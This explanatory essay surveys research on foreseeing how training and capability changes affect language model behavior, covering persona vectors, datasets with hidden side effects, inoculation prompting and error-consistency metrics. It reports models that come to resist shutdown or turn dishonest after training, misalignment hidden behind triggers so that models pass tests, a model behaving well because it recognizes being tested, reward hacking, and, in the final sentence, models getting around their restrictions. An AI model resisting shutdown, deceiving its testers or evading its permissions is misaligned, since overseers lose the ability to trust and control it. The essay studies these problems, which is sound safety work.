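If researchers can find what a dataset will change inside a model, they may not have to wait for the change. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025, with what they call *persona vectors*. They start with a trait, such as flattery, and have the model answer the same questions with instructions to show it and with instructions to avoid it. The average difference in the network's internal activity between the two sets of answers gives a direction, v. They then score a dataset by

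D = average of (h(x, y) − h(x, y₀)) · v

Here x is a prompt, y is the reply in the dataset, y₀ is the reply the model would have given on its own, and h is the network's average activity over a reply. A high score means the dataset would pull the model toward the trait. In experiments, the scores correlated closely with how much the trait increased after training. Betley and colleagues cite this work as evidence about the cause of emergent misalignment, since adding or subtracting such a vector changes how misaligned a model becomes.

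Developers can use a vector to predict whether training will produce a trait only if someone has already named that trait. When researchers trained a model on outdated names of birds, it began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. A developer who had vectors only for flattery and malice could not have used them to predict this change from the dataset.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a related method on subliminal learning. They averaged the network's activity over the training examples, added that average to its activity while it answered test questions, and counted how often it named a particular favorite. These are their results for one model:

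| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but badly underestimates the size, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also chose the best result from a range of settings, which makes the method look better than it is. Still, GPT-4o detected nothing in any of the four cases when given the same data. Forecasting took about a fifth as much computing time as training, so for a small dataset a developer might do better to train the model and check for side effects.

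In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, the largest test of foresight so far, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automatically searched for datasets that look like ordinary training data but produce one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or recommending drunk driving. They found 6,575 such datasets, most with about 150 examples each. They searched with a very small model, but 72 percent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried.

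They then showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviors each would produce. Most datasets produced several, so a random guess would be right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63 percent of trials, and a leading language model in 86 percent. The model did well partly because, when it missed the intended behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets produced. Always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. When only the intended behavior counted as correct, the researchers were right in 21 percent of trials and the model in 57 percent, against 12.5 percent for guessing.

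These figures probably make the side effects of training look less foreseeable than they usually are, because the search favored datasets whose effects other language models had failed to predict. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. But unlike a developer with a new dataset, the respondents knew that every dataset had a side effect and had a list of eight to choose from.

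### Asking for the bad behavior

Developers can use *inoculation prompting* to try to prevent a side effect without predicting its exact form. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, such as telling the model that cheating is acceptable on this task, and they leave it out when people use the model. If the instruction already accounts for the cheating, training is less likely to change the model's general character. The insecure-code study had already suggested this, since training on the same flawed code did no wider damage when the user had asked for it.

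In the Anthropic and Redwood study, such an instruction cut the other misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, although the model cheated as much as ever. *Shallow Beliefs* confirmed that such instructions help. It also tested training the model on invented documents to give it a belief that would serve the same purpose, which seemed likely to work. The model appeared to accept the belief, but its misalignment still increased. So even people who understood the remedy could not safely predict the effects of a similar one.

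*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. The model then behaves well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training data, and developers may wrongly conclude that the intervention worked.

### Regressions in ordinary software

Programmers call it a *regression* when a change to one part of a program breaks another. Someone might change how a payroll program stores dates, to suit a new report, and discover at the end of the month that the program no longer pays overtime. Programmers seldom foresee a particular regression, but they know that regressions happen, so they keep tests, add one for each bug they find, and run them all after every change.

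Since 2025, developers who fine-tune a model have had good reason to ask it some unrelated questions afterwards, which would catch another case like the insecure code. In that sense, a side effect becomes foreseeable once people know that kind of effect can happen, just as anyone could foresee a burn from the lamp in the Edinburgh manhole. It also helps to ask what sort of person would write the training answers. Someone who asked this about the outdated bird names would have thought of the 19th century, but the question doesn't help with sequences of numbers.

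The comparison with ordinary software fails when developers try to limit or trace the damage, much as Manheim said of repairs. A programmer can list the lines that use a date, but fine-tuning usually changes parameters that the model uses for everything, so developers can't list what to check. If 1,000 changes separate a working version of a program from a broken one, a programmer can find the faulty change in about ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half without the fault. To search a training set this way, developers would have to retrain the model at each step.

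Even then, they might not find particular examples that caused the problem. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, so removing a modest share of the bad examples could make the effect vanish, whichever ones the developers removed. In a mid-2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code study, discussed a dataset of harmless facts about one person, such as a favorite soup and composer. Together the facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model trained on them began to identify as him. Even a very thorough safety audit would have passed the data, because the harm came from the combination of facts.

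Companies that know this research well still miss such side effects. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered the problem only after releasing the model. It then used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8, much as a programmer adds a test after finding a bug.

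## Whether more capable models are more or less predictable

Companies replace their models every few months, so a test that catches one model's failures stays useful only if the next model fails in similar ways. Whether models become easier to predict as they improve depends on which aspect of their behavior people want to predict.

Suppose an airline gives its travel assistant a more capable model. The new model can be more predictable in one sense and less predictable in another. Its **success rate** will probably be higher, so anyone who forecasts that a booking will go through will be right more often. Predictability also depends on **consistency** (whether two identical requests get the same result), **fit with expectations** (whether the assistant fails on the trips that look hard to people), and **novelty** (whether it finds routes that nobody at the airline had considered).

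### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess". An assistant that books Porto every time a customer asks for Lisbon has a bias. If it books Porto, Faro or Lisbon depending on the run, its answers have variance. The researchers ran each model many times on the same questions and split its error into these two parts:

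error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The result is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if all its errors come from inconsistency.

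Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while a model improves in every respect:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The newer model's variance is half the older model's, and its total error is a quarter as large, but its error-incoherence has doubled.

On a test that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence equals the probability that the model passes. If that probability is q, bias² is (1 − q)², variance is q(1 − q), and the total error is 1 − q, so variance divided by error is q. A model that improves from passing 10 percent of the time to 60 percent therefore goes from 10 to 60 percent error-incoherence, although it fails less than half as often. The researchers scored programming tasks this way, using each task's automatic checks. For multiple-choice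 questions, they used a related measure based on the probability of each option.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They answered exam questions from MMLU and graduate-level science questions from GPQA, repaired programs from SWE-bench, and answered questions about AI risk, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For MMLU and GPQA, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt for each sample, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

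The clearest result is from Hägele and colleagues, who found that models' errors were less consistent on questions the models reasoned about for longer and on programming tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy.

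The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When answers are scored pass or fail, a model that goes from always failing a hard question to sometimes answering it correctly becomes less consistent as it improves, which may partly explain this trend.

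The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. The larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues infer from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Such a bias could remain after other errors had shrunk, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

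### Objections and replies

LessWrong writer RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that "incoherence" suggests much more than the researchers measured. Under their measure, a model whose tiny error is nearly all variance counts as highly incoherent, even though it might pursue a harmful aim very competently, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team revised its blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

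Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, apologized for sloppy parts of the post but defended the paper, arguing that a model whose errors are mostly variance would be better because any unintended goal would vary between copies and over time. That is reasonable when many copies have to work together to do harm, but less reassuring when a single mistake is enough.

They also disagreed about the effect of model size. RobertM pointed out that for Google's Gemma 3 models, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three kinds of evidence showed a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. These were the small networks and a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations, AI models and famous humans. The survey is weak evidence because respondents judged coherence in a much looser sense. RobertM observed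 that the smaller networks were biased because they lacked ability, which is little evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal. The experiments on language models are the most relevant, and they show no general trend in either direction. This fits Sohl-Dickstein's summary that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce error-incoherence.

RobertM's most serious complaint is that the study leaves out AIs that deceive their testers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceiver would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which the measure counts as bias. But the measure can only count outcomes that occur during the tests. If a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, researchers will see only its unintentional mistakes. Its measured error-incoherence could then be high even if it would consistently do harm in real use.

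A commenter on the same post offered a better argument for the measure. If models became very competent before they acquired the right goals, they would know how to pursue the wrong ones, so their failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against models developing in that order, though I think it is weak.

 Exam questions and program repairs give a model little opportunity to pursue anything except the right answer.

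Another LessWrong post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, challenges the result that longer attempts vary more. A short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify only a few of a multiple-choice question's options, while a longer chain can justify more. The questions themselves would then cause the extra variation, whatever model was answering. This objection is weaker for SWE-bench, which has no list of options but showed the same pattern.

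Alternatively, a model may reason longer when it is already unsure. The study's results fit this explanation, since error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the limit on how long models could reason. Unusually long reasoning is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be unreliable, but it doesn't follow that letting a model think longer makes it less consistent.

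*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors have several causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or weigh its principles badly. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency and proposes testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the prediction is right, developers could foresee many of these failures from the length of the task and prevent some of them with little effort.

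### Repeated runs and reworded requests

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, and ran each task five times with each model. An agent that succeeds on a task with probability p has a consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task.

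| Chance of success | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60 percent chance on every task scores 0.04. Their success rates are equal, but the airline could safely assign work only to the first, whose strengths are fixed. Progress can also reduce consistency for a while, as the table shows, because a model improving from 10 to 90 percent has to pass through 50.

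Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Other aspects of reliability, including calibration and robustness to changes in the task, improved with size. Recent models therefore estimate their success rate more accurately. On the general tasks, however, they were no better than earlier models at distinguishing their successful attempts from their failed ones, and some of the newest were worse.

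Rewording a request is a harder test than repeating it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 541 instructions, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words, and on nine close variants of each. Some variants rephrased the request, some added a harmless condition, and others changed a detail such as the word count. A model passed an instruction only if it followed all ten versions.

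In this test, the more capable models were usually more consistent. GPT-5 followed 95.9 percent of the original instructions and passed 78.4 percent of the sets of ten, while the smallest Qwen3 model scored 58.0 and 22.2 percent. Among the open models, LLaMA-3.3-70B passed the most sets, at 71.0 percent, and none of the others, including Qwen3-32B, passed more than 63.4 percent. Gemma-3-27B was an exception, ranking 17th among the open models on the original instructions but 7th on the sets of ten.

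GPT-5's failures also clustered on particular instructions, which a forecaster could learn to recognize. If it had a 95.9 percent chance of passing each version, independently of the others, it would have passed only about 66 percent of the sets (0.959¹⁰), but its actual score was higher.

A highly capable model may still respond inconsistently when a prompt is reworded. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models from nearly every major developer were close to perfect on abstract reasoning, but their scores for robustness to rewording ranged from 0.50 to 1.00.

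### Errors where people do not expect them

Even a perfectly consistent model can surprise its users if it fails at something they thought was easy. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues examined 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information, with 15 wordings for each. The researchers asked people how hard they expected the questions to be and compared those expectations with the models' errors.

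Larger models and those trained to follow instructions answered more questions correctly, and their answers depended less on the exact wording of the question. But the gains came mostly on hard questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 at medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy tasks. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy on the easiest questions. For most tasks, even the easiest questions were not answered reliably enough for a user to stop checking the answers.

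Early models often failed by giving no usable answer, which users could see at once, but later ones gave plausible wrong answers. When people in a second experiment judged whether answers were correct, they often accepted wrong ones. Only easy sums and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty were reasonably safe from this mistake, since anyone can check those quickly.

By this standard, a weak model can be easier to foresee than a strong one. The earliest models failed at simple sums, so nobody used them as calculators. Once models could add 50-digit numbers, people had reason to trust them with arithmetic, and a mistake on 3913 + 92 became a surprise. Vafa and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose one model gets everything right that another does, and more, but neither is always right or always wrong. Then people could choose their questions in a way that makes the stronger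 model perform worse in use. The proof does not show that people usually choose this way.

The *Nature* study stopped at GPT-4 and excluded models that reason at length or use tools. Later work has tested parts of its conclusion on newer models:

- *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from several simple tests. Almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every test. But on most of the original tests, the majority of apparent errors had come from wrong answer keys or bad questions, so models had been more reliable on easy tasks than their scores suggested.
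- *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading details to questions from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points on questions that a model had usually answered correctly. The models could identify the very hardest questions, but otherwise their ratings of difficulty barely matched their success.
- *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, what was hard for it had less in common with what was hard for people. The correlation fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. A program that read the network's internal activity before it answered could still predict its success.

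Together, these results make it likely that the mismatch persists in models newer than GPT-4, although none of them repeats the *Nature* study. The last result also shows that a model can become harder for people to predict while remaining predictable to a program with access to its internals.

Some evidence suggests, however, that models' errors can be predictable. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning problems. Changing a single word could make both people and models more or less accurate. Their errors were similar, and highly consistent from one model to another. On problems like these, someone who knows where people go wrong has a fair chance of predicting where a model will, and what developers learn about one model may apply to the next.

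### Errors that build up in long answers

People who see an accurate opening may trust the rest of an answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that this becomes riskier as models grow. The study had models write long factual answers, checked each claim, and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from start to end. For Qwen3 models on one set of questions, the estimates imply the following:

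| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | about 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | about 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | about 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | about 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | about 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | about 28% |

The study's title refers to the relative rise in error rate from the start of an answer to the end, which was about eleven times as large for the largest model as for the smallest. But the largest model was still more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest was at the start. In percentage points, the error rate rose by about 9 for the smallest model and by 15 to 23 for the others, with no steady increase as models got larger. Much of the apparent decline in reliability therefore comes from dividing by a smaller starting error rate, as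 with error-incoherence.

The study gives better evidence that errors cluster. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. An invented fact in a larger model's answer therefore gives a reader more reason to doubt the next sentence. The model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to these later errors, because it rises when the model begins to invent something and drops almost immediately, while the inventions continue. A common detection method based on that uncertainty gave scores about 30 percent lower for the later inventions than for the first ones, and the later ones were nearly four times as numerous.

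### Solutions nobody had considered

An assistant that can only follow the airline's standard procedure is easy to predict. To find the cabin upgrade solution, Claude Opus 4.5 had to combine two rules that the benchmark's designers had not considered together. As models improve, they will probably find more solutions like this. The result is often Vingean uncertainty, where the outcome is easier to predict than the steps the model takes to reach it.

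Novelty has rarely been measured, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used similar types of action across repeated runs of a task, in varying order. An auditor could therefore predict roughly which tools an agent would use, but not the sequence. The researchers also warn that training for consistency may discourage the exploration that leads models to new strategies. A company that wants new ideas from a model has to accept some unpredictability, and for brainstorming it would probably want a lot.

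Some unpredictability of this kind comes from errors in the test. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. On the 26 tasks without errors, nearly every agent's confidence matched its results better, because correct solutions it was confident in were no longer marked wrong.

### When success is nearly certain

The simplest argument for expecting capable models to be predictable is that if a model always succeeds, anyone who predicts success is always right. Even if the model sometimes fails, the best Brier score for a forecaster who knows only its success rate improves from 0.25 at 50 percent success to about 0.01 at 99 percent.

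Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect models but call it "practically vacuous" for current ones, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect models to remain imperfect because researchers keep designing harder tests. This seems too dismissive when the task is fixed. GPT-3 got three-digit addition right 80 percent of the time, so its answers were unpredictable, but a model that always gets it right has removed that uncertainty for good.

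The argument is weaker in practice, because people give better models harder work. A model with a 40-hour horizon will be more dependable than GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, but people will also give it week-long projects, where its success is again uncertain. A failure on these longer tasks wastes more work and may do more damage before anyone notices.

### Rare failures that cost a great deal

Suppose an airline's travel assistant fails on 1,000 of a million requests, and ten of those failures delete a customer's records. The airline needs to know which requests are dangerous far more than it needs a better estimate of the average failure rate.

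Even an imperfect predictor that ranks requests by danger would be valuable here. If it placed nine of the ten deletions in the riskiest 1 percent of requests, staff could catch those nine by reviewing 10,000 requests. Without a ranking, they would have to review about 900,000 to expect the same result. Such a ranking depends on telling successes from failures, and recent agents are not consistently better at that, even though they are better calibrated.

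Averages can hide severity too. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits four minor violations in 100 tasks scores the same as one that commits a single severe violation, 0.99. If the minor violation is a badly worded receipt and the severe one is a deleted database, few companies would consider these equal. The researchers partly address this by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score and treating any decline in it as a separate warning. In their airline tests, the most capable models broke the rules least often and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

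How consistently an agent fails affects which remedy works. If an agent has an independent 10 percent chance of error on every task, taking the majority result of three runs cuts the error rate to 2.8 percent. If it always fails on the same 10 percent of tasks, voting doesn't help, but testing those tasks once will reveal the failures. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent that has deleted a database can't average several attempts.

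For rare but serious failures, then, it is most useful to predict where they are likely and how bad they could be. New kinds of failure are harder to predict because a predictor trained on past failures may not recognize them. The airline can still limit the damage without predicting the failure, for example by not giving the assistant permission to delete records. That works unless the assistant finds a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.
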